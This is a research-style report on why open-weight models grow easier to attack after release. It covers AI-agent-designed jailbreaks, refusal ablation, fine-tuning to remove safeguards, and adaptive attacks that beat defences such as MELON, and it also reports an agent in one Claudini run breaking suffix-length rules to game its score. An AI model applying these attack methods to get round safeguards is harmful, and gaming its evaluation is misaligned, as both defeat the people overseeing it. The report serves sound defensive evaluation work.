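AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI instead reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that was so vulnerable to prefix attacks, before publishing its weights. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the launch post describes in unusual detail how Moonshot measured and lowered the model's ability to write working exploits.

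Reducing a model's ability to do something harmful should protect better than teaching it to refuse, but a low score afterwards doesn't prove that the ability is gone. Che and colleagues found that tampering can bring back hazardous biology capabilities that a model seemed to have lost. The most useful test of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore its hacking ability. An attacker might not need to fine-tune it at all, because Moonshot had already published Kimi K3, an earlier model on the same base.

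No developer appears to have published results from repeating its release tests on the same weights with attacks invented later. Companies may have done so privately, and outside researchers do run new attacks on old models. But the tests of newer attacks on gpt-oss covered in earlier sections mostly measured whether the model would comply with harmful requests, and several used only the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Their results don't show whether the training methods of late 2026 could bring gpt-oss-120b up to OpenAI's High level. OpenAI is well placed to find out, since it still has the weights, the tests and the 2025 scores.

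## Do better AI attackers endanger older models?

Attackers can use AI models to attack other models, and the attacking models keep improving after an open-weight model is released, while its refusals remain only as good as they were at release. In 2026, an attacker can have a new model write jailbreaks for an old one, or have AI agents (models that plan, run programs and act on the results) work on a better attack.

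### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues, whose experiments showed how well Llama 2 resists persuasion, tested how much the attacker's ability matters. To get attackers that wouldn't refuse, they fine-tuned 22 open-weight models on about 1,500 harmful examples from two of the 2023 attacks on Llama 2. Each attacker tried to persuade the targets to answer 50 HarmBench requests, for a total of 600 or more attacker-target pairs.

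The researchers measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test MMLU. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and success dropped quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's.

Test scores and success rates both lie between 0 and 1. To fit a straight line to them, the researchers converted both to an unlimited scale:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

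If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t)$$

and the predicted attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(k\delta + b)}}$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. The parameter $k$ sets how steep the curve is, and $b$ sets the success rate when attacker and target have the same score. The researchers fitted both separately for each target.

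For Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.41, $k$ is 1.45 and $b$ is −0.43. An attacker with the same score has a gap of 0 and a predicted success rate of $1/(1 + e^{0.43})$, or about 39%. The strongest attacker in the study, a version of Qwen2.5 72B, scored 0.62, so its gap is $0.49 - (-0.36) = 0.85$ and its predicted success rate is about 69%.

| Attacker's score | Capability gap | Predicted success on Llama 3.1 8B |
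|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Llama 2 7B) | −1.02 | 13% |
| 0.30 (Mistral 7B) | −0.48 | 24% |
| 0.41 (same as the target) | 0 | 39% |
| 0.62 (Qwen2.5 72B) | 0.85 | 69% |
| 0.80 (beyond the data) | 1.75 | 89% |
| 0.90 (beyond the data) | 2.56 | 96% |

The target is the same in every row. A tester using Mistral 7B as the attacker would have expected to succeed on about a quarter of the requests, and one using Qwen2.5 72B on more than two-thirds.

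Panfilov and colleagues mainly used their curves to make the opposite forecast. They held the attacker fixed at roughly the level of a human expert and let the targets improve, which suggests that human testers will find new models harder and harder to jailbreak. For a frozen model, the target stays fixed while attackers improve. The researchers recognise this too, and recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model.

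The curve explains about 75% of the variation in success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 16% for Llama 2 7B, one of the early Llama outliers. MMLU-Pro is also an indirect measure of attacking ability. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering. A model trained specifically to attack could do much better than its general score suggests.

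The score is also a questionable measure of defence, since it doesn't reflect how much safety training a model has had. Even good safety training may not be enough to protect a model. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model can reliably refuse plainly worded harmful requests and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

The last two rows of the table are the least certain. No attacker in the study scored above 0.62, and all used the methods of that time. Better methods moved the curve, so a forecast based only on the attacker's score could be too low. The study also compared many attackers over a short period rather than following one target for years.

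The table also matters little for people with their own copy of Llama 3.1 8B, who can remove its refusals. It matters more for customers of a business that runs the model, but even there the real rates may differ, because every target was tested with Llama 2's protective system prompt.

### AI agents that devise attacks

The attackers in that study followed procedures that people had written. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov and a partly different team tested whether AI agents could write better ones. They gave agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of more than 30 published methods of searching for attack suffixes. In each run, an agent wrote a new search method, tested it with a fixed amount of computing, looked at the result and tried again, up to about 100 times.

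The first target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks other models' messages against a safety policy. The agent developed its methods on one harmful request, and the researchers then tried them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method got 48% of those requests past the model, while the agent's best methods from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it.

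The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 hardened against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. The best new methods succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82%, even after a program had tuned its settings. The agents had never worked on this model, and had developed their methods by making three smaller models, including Llama 2 7B, produce random strings of tokens.

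In each comparison, the weights, requests and computing budget were the same, so the improvement came from the attack. But the tests were small, and the tasks were easier than committing a real crime. The prompt injection only had to make the model write "Hacked", and getting a request past a safety filter doesn't guarantee a useful answer from the model behind it.

Most of the gains came from recombining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The agents rarely came up with new ideas, so the results are improved versions of known attacks. The agents also relied heavily on the human research they were given. Opus 4.6 reduced the error it was trying to minimise to 0.12 when it had the whole collection, but only to 2.12 when it started with just GCG, the 2023 suffix search, even though it could look for other methods online.

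*Claudini* describes these results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, partly because the agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea. Some of their apparent progress was also false. Late in one run, Claude began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points, which improved its score on the practice request but not on new ones.

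The paper describes the potential for serious misuse as limited, partly because the new methods work only for attackers with access to the target model's weights, but anyone attacking an open-weight model has that access.

### Old jailbreaks, new results on gpt-oss-120b

Agents can improve ordinary prompt attacks in much the same way. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned 47 published jailbreaks into programs and gave them to an agent based on Kimi K3, whose weights are public. The agent revised the attacks, combined them and invented others, using the responses of four target models, including gpt-oss-120b, to decide what to change.

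Revision improved 44 of the 47 attacks and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. One attack's rate rose from 0.5% to 60.5%, so an attack that looks useless in a release test may work once revised.

The researchers then held the attacks fixed and tried the strongest ones on 50 new requests. The table shows the range of success rates for gpt-oss-120b and for GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model that the agent hadn't practised on.

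| Attacks | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Five originals | 10–44% | 4–68% |
| Five revised versions | 74–98% | 30–92% |
| Three combinations | 92–100% | 56–86% |
| Three new attacks | 96–100% | 42–68% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that AI attackers can endanger an already released model. OpenAI had published gpt-oss-120b more than a year earlier, and its weights were the same in every row of the table. But the table doesn't measure the change since release, because two of the five originals date from 2026. One language model also judged all the answers, although its judgments closely matched a human check of a sample.

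The results for gpt-oss-120b are higher partly because the agent had practised on it. Across three models it hadn't practised on, the selected originals averaged 37.5% and the agent's attacks averaged 64.6%. One attack that had averaged 96.5% on the practice targets reached only 12% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. But an attacker targeting one frozen model can practise on it in private for as long as they like.

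The agent's own ability accounts for only part of the danger. In a test on 20 requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, an agent allowed ten messages per request succeeded on 25% of them without a collection of attacks. The original collection raised this to 50%, and adding the improved attacks raised it to 75%. An old model can therefore become easier to attack when someone publishes a better collection, even if no better attacking model has come out.

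These methods don't necessarily require much hardware. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent rewrites attack programs entirely through calls to hosted models, without training anything. Automation also seems to help human attackers. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an analysis of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The people who automated their attacks may have been more skilled to begin with, which could explain part of the difference.

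None of these studies had agents devise new ways to ablate or fine-tune a model. For open-weight models, that would be a more important experiment, particularly if it tested safeguards designed to survive tampering. It seems feasible, because *Claudini* cites other projects in which agents used the same trial-and-error approach to improve how language models are trained.

### The same tools before release

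Some testers already use AI attackers too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute sent thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

OpenAI has trained its own attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). Training started with GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing as OpenAI had recently used for reinforcement learning on its production models. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, mostly prompt injections, and the defending models earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders learned to stop one kind of attack, the attacker had to find another.

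In a smaller experiment, the researchers saved copies of the attacker and the defender at different stages of training and tested them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved defender. Each saved defender was in effect a small frozen model, so this is close to a direct test of what happens when only the attacker improves.

They also collected attacks from the main training run and replayed them on GPT models that hadn't taken part. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on the later ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better attacker, because OpenAI had trained the later models more heavily against such attacks.

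GPT-Red also found more successful attacks than GPT-5.5, the model it started from. The two did about equally well on the easy tasks in a set of ten data-theft tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding more attacks. The improvement came from special training, and a general knowledge test such as MMLU-Pro would probably not show it.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack disguises its instructions as the target's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted this attack 5.2% of the time, compared with 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

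The training also gave GPT-5.6 some protection against attacks that OpenAI had left out of it, which is the strongest argument for giving testers better tools. On several sets of held-out attacks and tasks, the model resisted more than half of the attempts, and 89% in the best case. But GPT-Red had written many of those attacks, so the results are weaker evidence of how the model would hold up against a stronger attacker built a year later. OpenAI had also given GPT-Red less training on jailbreaks for dangerous information, which are the main concern with open-weight models.

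Automated research can also help defenders find the cause of a weakness. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an automated researcher write down, before each attack, why it expected the attack to work and what result would prove it wrong. Attacks based on the explanations that survived repeated tests succeeded in 47.0% of new cases, compared with 32.8% for the best earlier method. Fixing the conditions that those explanations identified reduced attack success on one benchmark by 41 percentage points, but a fix of this kind protects only the people who install it.

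### Why timing favours the attacker

Better tools help both sides, but testers of an open-weight model can use only the tools that exist before its release. Attackers can use those and everything that comes later. If the attacker's score rises from $a_0$ on release day to $a_1$, the capability gap becomes

$$\delta_1 = \delta_0 + \text{logit}(a_1) - \text{logit}(a_0)$$

The target's score is fixed, so the gap changes only when the attacker's score does. For Llama 3.1 8B, going from an attacker that scores 0.62 to one that scores 0.90 adds 1.71 to the gap and raises predicted success from 69% to 96%. A company that keeps replacing its hosted model can raise the target's score too, which would keep the gap from widening.

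Safeguards on newer AI systems are improving, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, although the British government institute found a way around them in every system it tested. Those improvements don't protect copies of older models.

Testers do have one important advantage. If they find an attack before release, the developer can still train the model further or decide not to publish it, whereas after release it can't fix the copies. The developer may also have a stronger model in-house than the one it is about to publish. If it uses the stronger model as the attacker, its test may cover what outsiders will be able to do until they get a model that is as good.

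*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand attacks devised by AI agents. This is sensible, but the result depends on which agent is used. When the researchers gave the same task to four agents, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 did far better than any earlier method, while GLM-5.1 did worse than the best earlier method with tuned settings. A tester who used only GLM-5.1 could have concluded that agents added little to the danger, even though an attacker could have been using one of the better agents at the same time.

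A developer can also repeat the test after release with each new generation of attackers. Businesses that still run the old model could use the results to decide whether to add a filter or move to a newer model. Attackers could also use them to learn which old models are worth keeping.

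## Can tests anticipate attacks that do not exist yet?

A tester can't run an attack that nobody has invented, but most new attacks build on older work. If that work was public when a developer released a model, the tester had some basis for anticipating the attack. The table shows whether this was the case for ten attacks from the earlier sections, grouped by the three meanings of "new".

| Attack | Model and its release | What was already public | Kind of "new" |
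|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix search with gradients, July 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | Automated prompt search (AutoPrompt, 2020) | Improved |
| Changed sampling method, October 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | The sampling settings themselves | Untried |
| Fine-tuning to remove refusals, October 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | LoRA (2021) and a 2022 proposal to block harmful fine-tuning | Untried |
| Template and random search, April 2024 | Llama 2, July 2023 | Random search (1963), used against image classifiers in 2020 | Improved |
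| Many-shot prompting, April 2024 | Llama 2, July 2023 | In-context learning; few-shot jailbreaks appeared during 2023 | Improved |
| Refusal-direction ablation, June 2024 | Llama 2, July 2023 | Concept erasure and early activation steering | Close to unknown |
| Distillation from R1, January 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B, December 2024 | Distillation, but not the teacher model | Improved |
| 23 prefix strategies, 2026 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Prefix attacks (by 2023) | Untried |
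| Fine-tuning on one request, February 2026 | gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | The training algorithm (February 2024) | Improved |
| Refusal-direction ablation, August 31, 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 28, 2026 | The complete method (June 2024) | Untried |

Ablation appears twice because the method was public when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 but not when Meta released Llama 2.

Even so, Meta could have built on existing research. Researchers were already using concept erasure, which removes a concept such as gender from a model's internal numbers by projecting out a direction, the same subtraction that ablation uses. Others were experimenting with activation steering, which shifts a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) cites several such papers from 2023, including one from June, a month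 before Llama 2's release, and one from December that steered Llama 2 itself. But by July 2023 nobody had published the finding that refusal depends on a direction an attacker can erase. A very good tester might have guessed it, but it would be harsh to blame one who didn't.

The many-shot entry is also debatable, since a tester in July 2023 may not have seen a few-shot jailbreak. But researchers already knew that models continue patterns in their prompts, and trying this with harmful examples required no new theory.

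A table like this makes foresight look easier than it was, because the right forerunner is easy to pick out once the later attack is known. A tester in 2023 had a large literature to choose from, and most of it never led to a successful attack. When Zou and colleagues published their suffix attack, two of the older search methods they compared it with barely worked.

There is some evidence that the right forerunner would have been informative. Che and colleagues ran both AutoPrompt and the 2023 suffix search on the same 65 models, and the two attacks' results had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The older method would therefore have picked out mostly the same weak models. (The experiment measured how well each attack recovered suppressed biology knowledge, so the correlation might be different for refusals.)

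Some testers also left out attacks that were already known. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama 3 report, like its Llama 2 report, describes no tampering tests, even though four teams had published fine-tuning attacks on Llama 2 by the time the Llama 3 report came out.

### Testing with attacks the designers haven't seen

One way to approximate attacks that don't exist yet is to set aside some existing attacks while a defence is being designed, then test the defence against them.

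Image-recognition researchers tried to anticipate new attacks years before anyone was jailbreaking chatbots. An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on altered images. Most researchers limited how far the alterations could change the pixels, then tested the model on the same kind of alteration.

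*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test built from six attacks. Four were new and imitated fog, snow, JPEG compression errors and a visual texture. Existing training methods could not have prepared models for these four, so the experiment is unusually close to the real problem of attacks invented after a model's release.

They scored a model $M$ against each attack $A$ at six strengths, $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_6$:

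$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

The score is the sum of the model's accuracies under an attack, divided by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that same attack can achieve, and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as one trained specifically for the attack.

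An ordinary model scored an average of 14.0 across the six attacks, and the best model trained on a single kind of pixel change scored 50.7. The training helped against attacks it hadn't included, but only about half as much as training against each attack directly. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 86.7% to 76.8%. Training on two kinds of pixel change at once took twice as much computing and raised the score only to 50.9.

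Training against a stronger version of the known attack sometimes made a model less robust to other attacks, which a test using only the known attack would miss. When Kang and colleagues made one kind of pixel attack eight times stronger during training, the model's score against that attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but its average score against the six held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues tried to get broader protection by disturbing the model's activations during training instead of its inputs. Let $f$ be the early layers of the model, $g$ the later ones and $L$ the error on the correct answer $y_i$. Latent adversarial training solves

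$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\bigl(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\ y_i\bigr)$$

For each example $x_i$, training first finds the perturbation $\delta_i$ that does the most damage within a size limit, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model withstands it. The hope is that many different inputs cause failures by pushing the activations into the same bad states, so a model that can handle those states should also withstand inputs it wasn't trained on.

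On 18 held-out image attacks from an expanded version of Kang's benchmark, this method improved the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy 68% more than training on altered images did. Most versions of the model trained on altered images became less robust to the held-out attacks.

The results for language were much weaker. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage shrank to 1.1%. The researchers also trained Llama 2 7B, but they didn't test it against jailbreaks. Their threat model excludes attackers who can change activations, so the results don't show whether the method would stop ablation.

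### How far held-out attacks can stand in for future ones

Suppose that a model resists $n$ held-out attacks. If those attacks and the next one to appear were random draws from the same pool, each of the $n + 1$ attacks would be equally likely to be the odd one out. Therefore

$$P(\text{first } n \text{ attacks fail and the next succeeds}) \le \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 18 held-out attacks, the chance would be at most 1 in 19, or about 5%, which sounds reassuring.

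Attackers read about the model, see what it resists and look for something else that works, so new attacks are not a random sample. Testers can also hold out only attacks that people have already invented. In 2023, a tester could have held out half of all published jailbreaks without including anything like ablation.

The number of attacks in a test can exaggerate their variety. In experiments by Che and colleagues, the success of different prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, so five such attacks provide much less information than five unrelated ones would. Holding out a whole attack mechanism is a harder and more realistic test than holding out a few prompts, but it still can't include a mechanism that nobody knows.

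### Using fine-tuning to estimate the damage from unknown prompts

Testers who can't guess the next attack can try giving themselves more power than the attacker will have. Engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load, and Che and colleagues propose a similar approach for language models. They suggest that a tester who changes the weights may discover how much harm a future prompt could draw out, without finding the prompt.

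The researchers tested this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B whose knowledge of hazardous biology had been suppressed. They made 64 of them by training with eight suppression methods and saving the model at eight points for each method, and the other was a publicly released TAR model. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each version. None of the suppression methods had trained on the prompt attacks, so those attacks could stand in for ones that had not been invented yet.

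On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also took little compute, at most a few dozen training steps, while the suffix search ran the model thousands of times. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score on hazardous biology by more than 25 percentage points. One step on harmless texts can't have taught the model that much about hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

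In a stricter test, the UK AI Security Institute supplied a private prompt attack that the people who trained the models could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. That is a good result for a method that takes few resources, but on the other five models, a tester who treated the fine-tuning score as the worst case would have been wrong.

Even 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models all descend from one original and eight snapshots of the same training run tend to share weaknesses. The number of independent cases is probably closer to eight than to 65.

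Other tampering attacks were more useful for ranking models than for finding the worst case. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text recovered less knowledge, but their results correlated with those of the private attack. When the researchers used the results of four attacks to predict the result of the worst prompt attack, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. It didn't improve predictions of how well prompt attacks would do on average.

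The approach did less well outside the original setting. On eight of nine models trained to refuse or comply with harmful requests, fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The exception was a model already trained to comply. But the tampering results generally didn't exceed the success rate of Cascade, a private attack that spreads its prompts over several turns of conversation, though they did show which models were more vulnerable to it.

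Changing the subject of the test also caused problems. The researchers compared the tampering results with a separate biology test from the UK institute. Once they allowed for the general similarity between the two tests, most of the tampering attacks predicted little about the biology results. Developers should therefore be careful about using fine-tuning results in one subject to rule out future trouble in another.

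### Is fine-tuning a true upper bound?

There is a good theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning to beat prompting. If some prompt makes a model give harmful answers, then a trainer could in principle teach the model to give the same answers without the prompt. Let $s$ be a score for harmful ability, $p$ a prompt attack and $\Delta$ a change to the weights $\theta$. Then

$$\max_{\Delta}\ s(\theta + \Delta) \ \ge\ \max_{p}\ s(\theta, p)$$

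Nobody can calculate the left side of the inequality. A tester tries some training methods, data and settings, and ends up with one change, $\hat{\Delta}$. The resulting score, $s(\theta + \hat{\Delta})$, may be well below the true maximum, so a future prompt could score higher. For example, suppose the true maximum is 70, the best future prompt reaches 60, and the tester's fine-tuning reaches only 45 (invented numbers). The inequality holds, but the tester has underestimated the prompt.

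TAR, a defence trained on simulated fine-tuning attacks, shows how testing with one set of attacks can fail to predict the results of another. The best tampering attack by Che and colleagues raised the hazardous biology score of their own TAR model only to 36%. Qi and colleagues used different fine-tuning settings on the published TAR model and got above 60%. The two models weren't identical, but a tester who had seen only the 36% result would have had little reason to expect a score above 60%.

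Removing the limit on fine-tuning solves this problem, but the resulting upper bound, though true, wouldn't help anyone decide whether to release a particular model. Casper and colleagues point out in their review of open-weight risks that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough training. At the extreme, an attacker could ignore the original weights and train a new model in their place. The upper bound would then be the same for every model of that size and design, whether or not its developer had made it safe.

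A useful fine-tuning test needs a budget, so it can only estimate what a certain kind of attacker could do with the methods available at the time. This was true even of OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, which had a large budget.

Fine-tuning is best treated as the strongest known method within a budget. It covers more attacks than prompts do because it doesn't depend on guessing how an attacker will phrase a request. The case for it is stronger for removing refusals than for measuring abilities. Once a model answers every request, no jailbreak can make it refuse less, but a better training method might still make its answers more dangerous.

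### Forecasting a known attack from early results

The power law for many-shot prompting can let testers see that attack coming before it works.

Suppose a tester tries prompts with 1, 4 and 16 examples and gets average negative log probabilities of 5.00, 3.30 and 2.18 (invented numbers again). Each time the number of examples quadruples, the value falls by about a third. If that continues, it will reach 1.44 with 64 examples and 0.95 with 256, a typical probability of about 39%. The tester can work this out without a model that accepts such long prompts. At 16 examples the typical probability is only about 11%, so a simple test of whether the attack succeeds might have recorded very few successes.

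A developer who had plotted such a curve in 2023 would have had good reason to worry about longer context windows.

The forecast can fail if the curve flattens, because the floor of the power law is hard to estimate from short prompts. It can also fail if the model behaves differently on longer prompts, as several models did in tests by Kim and colleagues.

A curve of this kind describes only one class of attack. Even precise measurements of many-shot prompting don't show how easily someone could erase the refusal direction. Curves can therefore help anticipate improved attacks, but not the others in the table.

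### What happens when attackers adapt

The main evidence against trusting these methods too far is the record of defences that looked strong on release and were later broken. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), set a demanding standard for image classifiers, that a strong defence should resist future attacks as well as existing ones within the stated threat model. Since nobody can run future attacks, the paper recommends that researchers try an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is finished and with full knowledge of how it works.

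By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, but many could still be broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose defences that covered different ideas and reported all the results, so the sample wasn't limited to easy targets.

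The problem was mostly the testing. Designers often tested their defence with an attack that had broken someone else's, without adapting it. One defence deliberately scrambled the gradients that many attacks follow, which can make those attacks fail without making the model safer. In such cases, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying a search that doesn't need gradients. They built all their attacks from tools that were already well known.

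The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks repeatedly generated prompts, scored the results against the defended model and used the best prompts to generate better ones. Depending on the defence, the prompts came from a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a genetic search or a gradient method.

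| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate program that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
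| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

Of the defences in the table, circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign matter most for open-weight models because, unlike the others, they change the weights, so every copy of the model includes them. MetaSecAlign allowed only 2% of the attacks in a fixed test set to succeed. Circuit breakers nearly stopped a standard suffix search in tests by Muhamed and colleagues.

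Researchers checked these successes by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't just exploited flaws in the scoring program. But they gave the attacker a lot of computing power and didn't try to measure how much more effort each defence required of an attacker. A defence that turns a five-minute attack into a two-day one would count as broken in this study, even though it might put off many casual attackers.

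The attack on MELON shows why some attacks can't be held out in advance. MELON protects an AI agent from instructions hidden in the material it reads. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and flags an attack if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. A general search got past MELON 76% of the time. When the researchers added a description of MELON to the search, it soon found attacks that told the model to ignore the hidden instructions whenever it was summarising, and success rose to 95%. Nobody would have put that trick in a test set before MELON existed, because it would have had no purpose.

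People outperformed automated attacks in a contest held by Nasr and colleagues. The more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario in the comparison, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A release test that relies only on automated attacks may therefore miss attacks that a large group of determined people will find.

Both studies are somewhat encouraging for testers. Kuo and colleagues broke TAR and SEAM with attacks that were already well known, and Nasr and colleagues also relied on existing ideas, so somebody willing to spend time on the particular defence could have foreseen most of these failures. This fits the table at the start of this section, where only one attack in ten comes close to an unknown mechanism.

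AI may make it easier to develop new attacks before release. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. *Claudini* cites a later benchmark in which the best AI agents succeeded 21% of the time against real defences for image classifiers, and newer agents would probably do better. In its own experiments, agents mostly recombined published attacks, and the two best agents independently found the same idea. If different agents tend to find the same improvements, a tester who runs one before release has a fair chance of finding what an attacker's agent will find later, though the chance is smaller if the attacker's agent is much better.

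How testers add up their results also matters. Many reports give the success rate of the strongest single attack, but an attacker can use a different attack for each request. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each input and then averaging. If $s_{a,i}$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 when it fails, then for $n$ requests

$$\max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{a,i} \ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a s_{a,i}$$

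Suppose one attack works on the first 50 of 100 requests and another works on the other 50. Each attack alone has a 50% success rate, but an attacker with both would achieve 100%. Some apparent surprises after a release may just be people combining attacks that the developer had tested separately.

### What the designers of DES knew

Cryptographers have faced the same problem for longer. An IBM team developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher, around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. Around 1990, Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that compares how pairs of related messages change during encryption. DES resisted it surprisingly well.

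Coppersmith, who had worked on the design, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The IBM team knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the cipher's internal tables to withstand it. As a result, an attacker needs the target machine to encrypt more than $10^{15}$ bytes of text that the attacker has picked. The team kept quiet about the attack after talks with the National Security Agency, because the technique would also work on many other ciphers.

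The designers were preparing for an attack they already knew about, though to outsiders the defence seemed to anticipate it by 16 years. An AI developer could do the same by finding attacks privately and testing against them before release. Its results might then hold up better than a list of public jailbreaks would suggest.

The designers had less success with an attack they apparently didn't know. Matsui (1994), in *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher*, showed how to break DES by approximating it with linear equations. The attack needs about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) messages whose contents the attacker knows but doesn't have to choose. IBM had considered this general kind of weakness, and one of its design rules kept every output of the tables from being too close to a linear function of the inputs, but that wasn't enough to rule out Matsui's method.

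Even so, the new attack took a lot of computation, because DES had been built with a large security margin. Matsui needed twelve computers and fifty days to recover one key in an experiment. Llama 2's refusals had no comparable margin, and once ablation was discovered, an attacker could remove most of them from the 70B model for less than $5.

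## What should a release decision assume about later attacks?

A developer can plan for the removal of a model's refusals without predicting how someone will do it. People have removed refusals from open-weight models with prompts, weight edits and fine-tuning, often for a few dollars. A cautious developer can assume this will happen and assess what the model would do without its refusals.

### Judging a model without its refusals

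Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turned that question into a measurement. Ideally, they would have asked models realistic dangerous questions and checked the answers against an expert's, but no such test existed and publishing one would itself be risky. They multiplied two safer measurements instead:

$$D = c \times a$$

Here $c$ is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, and $a$ is its accuracy on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons and hacking. The safety gap is the difference in $D$ between the model with its safeguards removed and the model as released.

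To measure compliance, the researchers used a language model to write 1,111 harmful questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, and an automatic judge to score the answers. To measure accuracy, they counted the answer letter with the highest probability as the tested model's answer, so refusing couldn't lower its score.

Researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with answers or by ablation, though the largest model was too big for them to ablate. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy on biology questions, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest.

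If both models complied with 95% of requests once their safeguards were removed, $D$ would be about 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. With safeguards intact, most of the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. A tester who left the safeguards in place would have thought the 405B model about as safe as the 1B one. Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern.

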